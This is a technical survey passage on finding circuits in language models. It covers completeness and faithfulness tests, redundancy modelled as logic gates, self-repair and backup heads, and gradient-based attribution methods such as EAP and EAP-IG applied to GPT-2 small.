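A circuit can pass the removal test without being able to do the task. If two heads are both required, removing either one stops the model from doing the task, so a circuit that contains only one of them passes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, derive the general rule by treating connections as logic gates. When several connections are interchangeable, the smallest faithful circuit needs only one of them, so testing for faithfulness doesn't detect that the others are missing. The removal test has the same gap when several connections are jointly required, because the smallest circuit that passes it needs only one of them.

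Yu and colleagues report a case of the second kind, an IOI circuit that ACDC, the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, had found in GPT-2 small. With the circuit removed, the model chose the right name 50.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But the circuit alone was right only 51.6% of the time. Yu and colleagues also trained a circuit to pass both tests. It scored 100% alone, and the model scored 49.2% without it. They used zero ablation throughout, and a milder ablation could give different figures.

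Circuits can also match in faithfulness but differ in completeness. Chen and colleagues compared circuits built from noising alone with circuits of the same size built from noising and denoising together, using three tasks in GPT-2 small and sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. The two kinds were about equally faithful, but removing the combined circuits did more damage, which showed that they were more complete.

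Low accuracy after removal also does not prove that the information is gone. A model that always chose the wrong name would score 0% while still telling the two names apart. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds a test of whether the model's performance without the circuit is statistically independent of the intact model's performance. If the two still vary together, some task-relevant information remains.

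Finally, removal may do damage because the circuit contains components that many tasks need. An extreme example is a "circuit" consisting of the whole model, which passes perfectly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues correct for this by removing the same heads while the model does other tasks and subtracting the average harm:

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task).

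The correction can turn a good score into a bad one. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because removing the supposed circuit harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the task it was meant to explain.

The choice of measure also affects which circuits a search produces. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, which looks for heads whose removal does the most damage, with one that optimises faithfulness. The latter produced the more faithful circuits in eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, while theirs did better on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen.

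## Why redundant components escape single-component tests

In the imaginary model with two identical chains of heads, ablating any one head changes nothing, because the other chain still produces the answer. A researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The result of such a test depends on how the tested component combines with others.

### Two components and three ways to combine them

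Suppose a model's score *M* depends on two components, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. They could combine in three simple ways:

- OR: *M* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so either component is enough.
- AND: *M* = *ab*, so the model needs both.
- Sum: *M* = *a* + *b*, so each adds its own share.

Noising *a* sets it to 0 while *b* stays at 1. Denoising *a* sets it to 1 while *b* stays at 0. The results for *b* are the same by symmetry.

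| Combination | Clean score | After noising *a* | Corrupted score | After denoising *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When two components form an OR, noising either one alone has no effect, but noising both destroys the answer. Denoising either one restores the whole score. When they form an AND, noising either one removes the whole score, but denoising either one alone has no effect. When their effects add, noising and denoising each reveal both components.

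Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit with path patching, putting values from the ABC prompts into a run on the original prompt. This was a form of noising, so their search was liable to miss heads that duplicate one another.

Testing components in pairs would expose an OR of two components, but exposing an OR of three requires testing all three together. GPT-2 small's 156 components form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider it infeasible to score them all in real models. Their method instead learns which sets are worth trying.

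### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the connections in a circuit. They treat a receiving component and the edges that lead into it as a gate. It is an AND gate if the receiver needs all of the edges, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each contributes independently.

Noising recovers every edge of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers every edge of OR and ADDER gates. With noising, the number of OR-gate edges found depends on the search method. ACDC permanently removes unneeded edges during its search. It discards the first edge of a two-edge OR gate because the second still works, then keeps the second because the gate now depends on it. Which edge survives depends on the search order. Methods that learn which edges to keep also retain only one, and which one depends on the starting values. Methods that estimate each edge's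 effect with all the others intact, such as the gradient-based method edge attribution patching (EAP), find neither.

To check this, Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if *x* is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(*x* − 1) acts as an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) as an OR gate. All three kinds of method behaved as predicted.

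The gates also determine the smallest set of edges that passes each test of a finished circuit.

| Gate | Edges needed for faithfulness | Edges needed to pass the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all | any one |
| OR | any one | all |
| ADDER | all | all |

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has four inputs. *A*₁ and *A*₂ feed an AND gate, *A*₃ and *A*₄ feed an OR gate, and the model adds the two results. If each gate outputs 1 when it is on, the full model outputs 2. A circuit with *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ also outputs 2, so it is perfectly faithful. But removing these three inputs leaves *A*₄, which keeps the OR gate on, so the rest of the model still outputs 1.

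A circuit with *A*₁, *A*₃ and *A*₄ has the opposite fault. Removing it leaves only *A*₂, which can't switch on the AND gate alone, so the score falls to 0 and the circuit passes the removal test. But the circuit is missing *A*₂, and removing *A*₂ from the model halves the model's score. When run alone, the circuit scores only 1. A circuit that passes both tests is guaranteed to contain all four inputs, but only if the components behave like ideal gates.

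### Gates in GPT-2 small

To look for gates in a trained model, Chen and colleagues built one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges, and edges found by both as ADDER edges. The sizes need to be similar because a much smaller denoising circuit, for example, would miss some ADDER edges, which would then be misclassified as AND edges.

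They tested the classification on the IOI task by removing one or two edges that lead to the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. They measured the change in the output with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing a single edge had little effect. This OR result partly follows from the definition, because an edge counts as OR only if noising did not identify it. Comparing one edge with two gives better evidence for AND and ADDER gates.

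The gates also fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function. For example, several Induction heads feed one S-Inhibition head, and any one of them may be enough. AND gates mostly join heads with different functions, as when an Induction head needs both a Duplicate Token head and a Previous Token head. ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than either of the other types.

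Circuits built with both noising and denoising were more complete than noising-only ones on all three of the team's tasks: IOI, greater-than and syntactic agreement (continuing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves"). The team searched for circuits with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. The gap was widest for EAP, as expected, because EAP finds no OR edges by noising.

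If a search keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, repeated runs should give different circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. The noising-only circuits always varied more than the combined ones. The table shows how many more edges the noising-only circuits differed by, on average, on the IOI task.

| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
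|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

EAP's results vary least between runs because it consistently leaves out OR edges instead of selecting only some of them. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is complete, since a method can miss the same components every time.

Chen and colleagues admit that it is hard to show the combined circuits are better, because they were hardly more faithful, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Their theory predicts this small difference in faithfulness, since a faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate. EAP is an exception because its noising-only circuits lack even that one edge, and were clearly less faithful than its combined circuits.

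### The Hydra effect

An OR gate has several inputs that are all active on the clean prompt. The backup heads in the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues discovered by ablating the Name Movers, instead change their behaviour when other heads are missing. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the direct effect and may also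 disrupt later layers.

When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this response the Hydra effect. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

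Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. On average the repair was incomplete. Rushing and Nanda find this reassuring for circuit discovery, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still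 stand out. A cut-off is more likely to misclassify borderline components.

### How models compensate for missing components

One mechanism is copy suppression. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) identified it in *Copy Suppression* as the main role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

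On IOI prompts, heads 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers, suppress the name that the Name Movers predict. If a researcher ablates the Name Movers, there is less to suppress, and the two heads stop lowering the answer's logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair among later heads to this change. The backup heads attend less to a name when the Name Movers are copying it, so without the Name Movers they attend to it more and raise its logit.

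Suppression can mask a component's effect in both noising and denoising. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds *x* to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3*x*, because the suppression disappears too. Restoring the early component in a corrupted run raises the logit by only 0.3*x*, because the later component responds to it again. Combining noising with denoising therefore solves the problem of OR gates but not that of suppression.

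Rushing and Nanda found such suppression in individual MLP neurons. A few neurons did much of the repair on any one token, but the neurons involved differed between prompts. When the researchers ablated one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on at most 16% of the tokens examined.

Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits, can also compensate for a missing head. It divides the stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor *S*′ and amplifies everything that remains. If no later component reacts, the change in the logit is

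Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × *logit* + (*S*/*S*′) × Δ*direct*.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it. If *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

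Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, found another form of compensation, which occurs inside single attention heads. Suppose a head puts half its weight on each of two positions that both hold the value 1, and none on a third that holds 0, so its output is 1. Ablating the attention score for either of the first two positions shifts the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Ablating both scores shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The two scores therefore act as an OR gate, which hides the importance of any earlier component that helps determine where the head attends. Edin and colleagues found this pattern to be common in large language models.

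Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The correction also adjusts to the strength of the previous layer's output, so ablating one layer should weaken the correction that follows. The paper did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the self-repair in the IOI circuit.

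### Do backup heads switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that stays idle until another one fails. Neither noising nor denoising would reveal a perfectly idle backup, since patching its output from one prompt into the other would change nothing. It writes nothing on the clean prompt because the main component is working, and nothing on the corrupted prompt because the task's information is missing.

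Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. An idle backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart, however accurate. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, first in the intact model and then with a chosen set of main components already removed. They rank candidates by how much the effect grows from the first ablation to the second.

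On the IOI task, removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The new method's ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues had labelled heads as backups based on the heads' behaviour after the Name Movers were removed. In a separate test that doesn't depend on those labels, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90.

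The method must start from a known set of main components, and it works less well elsewhere. Across 12 tests covering four types of head, its ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They argue that compensating components respond to the main component all the time, and that ablation only makes this visible. Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied this signal in steps, using a dose *λ* that is 1 at the normal value, 0 when the signal carries no information about the answer, and −1 at the value for the opposite answer. A component that switched on would stay level and then jump. Instead,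 each later component's contribution *E* roughly followed a straight line:

*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*.

*Own* is what the component contributes independently of the main signal, and the slope *γ* is how strongly it responds to that signal. A negative *γ* means the component counteracts the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all seven with negative slopes.

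This account fits some of the evidence from Gong and colleagues, who found that the backup heads already contribute in the intact model and respond more as more Name Movers are removed. But a constant response may not be visible in a normal run. If *own* is 1 and *γ* is −1, the component contributes 0 at the normal dose and 1 when the signal is removed, so it looks idle in the intact model even though its response to the signal never changes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line over this range doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

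They also found that layer normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation in their setting. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as an ablation does. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors fixed during ablation, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so normalization plays only a small part in the backup behaviour on IOI.

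It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues kept later heads from reading the part of the Name Movers' output that predicts the correct name, and most backup heads barely reacted. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia-410M. Ablating that model's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, made backup heads contribute more, but removing the retrieval heads' output only from what the backup heads read did not. A missing direct input is therefore not enough to explain the response.

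### Does a head that acts only after damage belong in the circuit?

One view is that a head that contributes nothing when the model is working normally doesn't belong in the circuit, because a circuit is supposed to explain how the model does a task and such a head plays no part in that. Ablation can also put a model into internal states that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of this, as the part due to layer normalization seems to be. If every component that responds to an ablation belonged in the circuit, the circuit would also depend on which ablation the researcher chose.

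One reason to include such heads is that a circuit without backups fails Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. Gong and colleagues measured how differently the circuit and the model respond to losing the three Name Movers. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the eight heads chosen by their method to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Including backups also has a practical use, because someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit needs to know what will take over.

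McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produces it or with the layers that would compensate if that layer were ablated. The choice depends on what the circuit is used for. A component that does nothing on ordinary prompts but compensates after an ablation should be left out of a list of what the model uses on those prompts, but has to be included when predicting how the model will respond to ablation.

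For the IOI circuit, the choice matters less than the name "backup" suggests, because the eight heads together contribute 0.57 even in the intact model, where four of them behave much like Name Movers. Rushing and Nanda also observed backup heads moving names on more general text with nothing ablated. At least as a group, these heads belong in the circuit on either view, though the label "backup" may not fit an individual head such as 9.7, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

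## How gradient-based attribution scores every head and MLP layer

Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads and followed only some of the routes between them. A search that scored every component would not depend on such choices. Activation patching can do this, but it needs a separate run of the model for each value it replaces. Patching every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small takes 156 runs per pair of prompts, which is manageable. Patching each connection would take far more runs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. The number is so large because every head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input reads the token embeddings and the output of every component in earlier layers.

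The computation required also grows with model size and prompt length. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the same family, has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a gradient-based approximation of this procedure is about 30,000 times faster.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

This approximation, called attribution patching, replaces the patched run with a short calculation. Let *a* be a component's output on the clean prompt and *a*′ its output on the corrupted prompt. Let *M*(*a*) be the logit difference on the clean prompt as a function of that output. Noising the component measures *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*) exactly. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the same quantity from the slope of *M* at the clean output:

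*M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*.

A component's output is a list of numbers, and the gradient ∂*M*/∂*a* gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with small changes in each number. The dot means that we multiply each number's change by its rate and add the results. For example, suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, 2). The score is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = −1, so corrupting the head should lower the logit difference by about 1. The second number has the larger gradient, but it contributes nothing because it is the same on both prompts. A component therefore gets a high score only if its activation differs between the prompts and the model's output is sensitive to that difference, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains for individual neurons.

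The estimate is exact if *M* is linear in the component's output, but it can be badly wrong if *M* curves between *a* and *a*′.

The saving in time comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks. It starts at the output and works back through the model, computing the gradient at each step from the gradients at the steps after it. Training needs the gradients for the model's weights, but the algorithm also computes gradients for the components' outputs along the way. Three passes therefore supply everything that the scores require:

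1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save those outputs too.
3. Run backpropagation from the logit difference on the clean prompt and save the gradient at every component's output.

Each score then takes a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring all 156 components takes about as much as four forward passes. The same passes score both heads and MLP layers, so there is no practical reason to leave the MLP layers out. The gradient at a component's output accounts for every path from there to the logits, including paths through later components, as ordinary activation patching does.

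Nanda's original version estimates denoising instead. It multiplies the gradient on the corrupted prompt by the change from the corrupted output to the clean one.

Because the estimate is linear, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. Adding scores across layers, however, can count the same effect twice. If an Induction head affects the answer only through an S-Inhibition head, both heads' scores include that effect.

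Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the two prompts must have the same number of tokens, because the calculation subtracts one run's activations from the other's position by position. The metric also can't be the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and every component would score zero. The logit difference does not have this problem.

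### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to every connection in the model and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from a sender *u* to a receiver *v*,

score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*ᵤ′ − *z*ᵤ) · ∂*M*/∂*x*ᵥ,

where *z*ᵤ and *z*ᵤ′ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and *x*ᵥ is the receiver's input on the clean prompt. The score estimates what would happen if *v* alone received the sender's corrupted output while every other component still received the clean one.

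One backward pass is still enough to score every edge, because a receiver's input is the residual stream, the sum of all earlier outputs. A small change to any of those outputs changes the input by the same amount, so all edges into a receiver share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the components and the token embeddings) and 445 receiving inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the final logits). The senders' differences and the receivers' gradients give all 32,491 scores.

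A component's attribution score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. But if a head helps the right answer through one edge and hurts it equally through another, the two scores cancel and the head appears irrelevant. Adding up the absolute values of the edge scores prevents this.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

A gradient describes the slope at only one point. If *M* is flat around the clean prompt but changes further along, EAP gives a score near zero even though corrupting the edge has a large effect. Hanna and colleagues address this problem with EAP-IG. The "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input a prediction depends on. EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings in *m* different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

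score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*ᵤ′ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*M*/∂*x*ᵥ(*e*ₖ), with *e*ₖ = *e*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*e* − *e*′).

Here *e* and *e*′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and *k* runs from 1 to *m*. With *m* = 5, the inputs are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean, and only the last corresponds to real text. With *m* = 1, the formula uses only the clean prompt, so it reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues tried up to 50 steps, found little difference above two steps, and chose five. Five steps take about five times as long as EAP. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient is not zero on the blended inputs.

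Averaging the gradient matters particularly for redundant components. In the earlier example, components *a* and *b* each equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. For the OR, *M* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so ∂*M*/∂*a* = 1 − *b*. For the AND, *M* = *ab*, so ∂*M*/∂*a* = *b*. If both components rise together from 0 to 1, so that *a* = *b* = *t*, the gradient is 1 − *t* for the OR and *t* for the AND, and each averages one half over the path.

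| Combination | ∂*M*/∂*a* | At the clean point | At the corrupted point | Average along the joint path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − *b* | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND | *b* | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The results for *b* are the same by symmetry. Each component changes by one unit, so each score is the same size as its gradient.

At the clean point, *b* is already enough to satisfy the OR, so changing *a* makes no difference and both components score zero. The scores at the two points match the results of noising and denoising exactly, because *M* is linear in *a* when *b* is fixed. So when EAP misses every OR edge, as Chen and colleagues showed, it may still be correctly estimating the effect of patching one edge, which is zero. The averaged gradient is different because *b* changes along with *a*, so on part of the path *b* is not yet enough on its own.

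With five steps, the averages are 0.4 for the OR and 0.6 for the AND, because the five points lie closer to the clean end. If *n* components can each do the job alone, each scores only 1/*n* on the full average, so a head with many duplicates may still fall below a cut-off.

EAP-IG moves the input embeddings along a straight line, but in a real network the components need not change steadily or together, as they do in this example. If *a* rose from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and *b* during the second half, the OR scores would be 0.75 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*. Even with averaging, a perfectly idle backup scores zero whatever the gradient, because its output is the same on both prompts.

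### From scores to a circuit

Researchers turn the scores into a circuit by first averaging each edge's score over many pairs of prompts. An edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can therefore average out to near zero. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored the edges of GPT-2 small on ten samples of IOI prompts and found that 9.1% of them had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. They suggest filtering out these edges, since an unstable sign may mean the score is mostly noise.

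Researchers then rank the edges by signed score or absolute value. With the formulas above, a negative score means that corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference, so the edge helps the model give the right answer. Some papers reverse the sign. On IOI, Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores for edges from the Name Movers and mostly positive scores for edges from the Negative Name Movers, as the heads' roles would suggest. Scores for edges from earlier heads, such as the Induction and S-Inhibition heads, were centred on zero.

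If researchers rank edges by how much they help, the edges from the Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, rank near the bottom. A circuit built from the top of that list may perform the task well, even better than the full model, but it leaves out two heads that strongly affect the model's answer. Ranking by absolute value keeps them, which is why Hanna and colleagues use it. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat the first ranking as a way to find the components that improve performance, and the second as a way to find every component with a strong effect in either direction. A search for missing components needs absolute values, because a circuit can be missing harmful components as well as helpful ones. However, Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking by absolute value may select too many harmful edges and make the circuit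 less faithful, so they reserve a minimum share of the circuit for helpful edges.

Simply taking the edges with the highest scores often leaves gaps, such as a head whose output is in the circuit but whose inputs are not. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the output:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. Look at all unused edges that lead into something already in the circuit. Add the one with the largest absolute score, together with its sender.
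3. Repeat step 2 until the circuit has the chosen number of edges.
4. Remove every component that has no incoming edges or no outgoing edges, and repeat until none remain.

Each component added to the circuit already has a route to the output, but it may lack an input. A component without an input receives only corrupted values and behaves as if it were outside the circuit, so removing it changes nothing.

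This procedure picks the best edge at each step, which does not guarantee the best overall set. Nikankin and colleagues used integer linear programming to find the set with the highest total score. The totals rose considerably but faithfulness hardly improved, which suggests that inaccurate scores are a bigger limitation than the selection procedure. Researchers who need only a list of heads and MLP layers can skip selecting edges and rank the 156 components directly. Both approaches require researchers to choose a cutoff, because the scores do not show where the circuit ends.

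### The earlier search by repeated patching

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues developed before EAP, automates the patching that researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the model's full graph and works from the output towards the input. At each component, ACDC replaces the value on one incoming edge at a time with its corrupted value and uses the KL divergence to measure how far the predictions move from the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge and later tests the edges into the component it comes from. ACDC needs one run per candidate edge, but it tests each edge with the earlier removals in place, whereas EAP scores every edge with the rest of the model intact.

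On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had already found by hand, and they made up part of it. On IOI, ACDC tended to miss the negative heads. It found none of them with the logit difference as its metric, and with the KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks, treating the hand-found circuits as the correct answers. At each cut-off, they counted how many of the circuit's edges a method recovered and how many other edges it included. EAP did best on two tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third. In a further test on the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone. The researchers were surprised by EAP's success because it only loosely approximates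 the patching that ACDC performs.

This comparison can't show whether the hand-found circuits are complete, because any component that EAP finds and researchers had overlooked counts as a mistake. Both papers acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are imperfect.

### How faithful the resulting circuits are

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and actual patching scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They tested whether the circuits could do the task instead of whether they matched earlier ones. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found IOI components had a faithfulness of zero, so a close match to an earlier circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit can do the task.

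EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. The gap was about 0.1 on greater-than and at least 0.2 on naming a capital city's country. It was largest on subject-verb agreement and on naming a thing's category. On agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because many of the selected heads had no inputs, so pruning removed every edge from the 100- and 200-edge circuits. EAP also scored the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, although a faithful circuit needs it. Ablating that same layer reverses the average logit difference on IOI.

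EAP-IG did less well on IOI. With logit difference as the metric, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly exceeded 0.8. Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute value, hoping to make their circuits complete as well as faithful, but found no satisfactory way to test for completeness.

Mueller and colleagues compared more methods on more models. For each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and measured the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1. The table gives this area for IOI, and 0 is the best possible value.

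| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Actual patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| The same with averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The good results for GPT-2 small are compatible with the plateau at 0.6, because circuits of up to 1,000 edges cover only the first 3% of the range of sizes. Actual patching may have done badly on Qwen because it was so slow that the researchers used fewer prompts. The results for whole components are poor partly because the benchmark measures size by counting all of a head's outgoing edges, so a circuit of whole heads is large even if every head in it matters.

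The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check directly for missing edges. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71, so EAP-IG's advantage in faithfulness did not make it better at recovering the complete circuit in this model. A slower version of EAP-IG, which blends the activations inside the model instead of the input embeddings, scored 0.81.

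### Use in 2026

EAP-IG remains the usual choice. Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default in their software library, which offers 13 discovery methods, ten of them from the EAP family. Researchers still compare new methods with that family. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs paraphrases of a prompt instead of a corrupted version. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it did about as well as the EAP methods or better.

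Researchers still use the simpler form, which scores components instead of edges. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used it to find attention heads that drive particular features in a model that processes both images and text. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects. It located neurons with a modified gradient method but directly tested whether each attention head was necessary and sufficient, which is practical because a model has far fewer heads than neurons.

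## When gradient scores are wrong, and how they are corrected

A component can get a low attribution score for two reasons. The gradient may misestimate the effect of patching the component, which a better estimate can correct. Or patching that component alone may really have almost no effect, which is typical of redundant components and which a better estimate would not change.

In a search for missing components, gradient scores that are too low do more harm than scores that are too high. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, note that researchers can catch falsely high scores by patching the highest-ranked components, but would have to patch all the rest to find every falsely low one.

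### Saturation

A gradient can miss a large effect when the model's output is flat near the clean prompt. Suppose *M* = 1 − (1 − *a*)², and corrupting the prompt moves *a* from 1 to 0. *M* then falls from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. But the slope, 2(1 − *a*), is zero at *a* = 1, so the first-order estimate is 0. The second derivative is −2, so the next term of the Taylor expansion is ½ × (−2) × (−1)² = −1, and adding it gives exactly the true change.

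This function also describes the OR from earlier, *M* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), when both components change together. But if *b* stays at 1, the slope, the curvature and the true effect of patching *a* are all zero, so adding more terms for *a* doesn't help. The redundancy appears only in the mixed derivative ∂²*M*/∂*a*∂*b* = −1, which measures how the slope for one component changes with the other.

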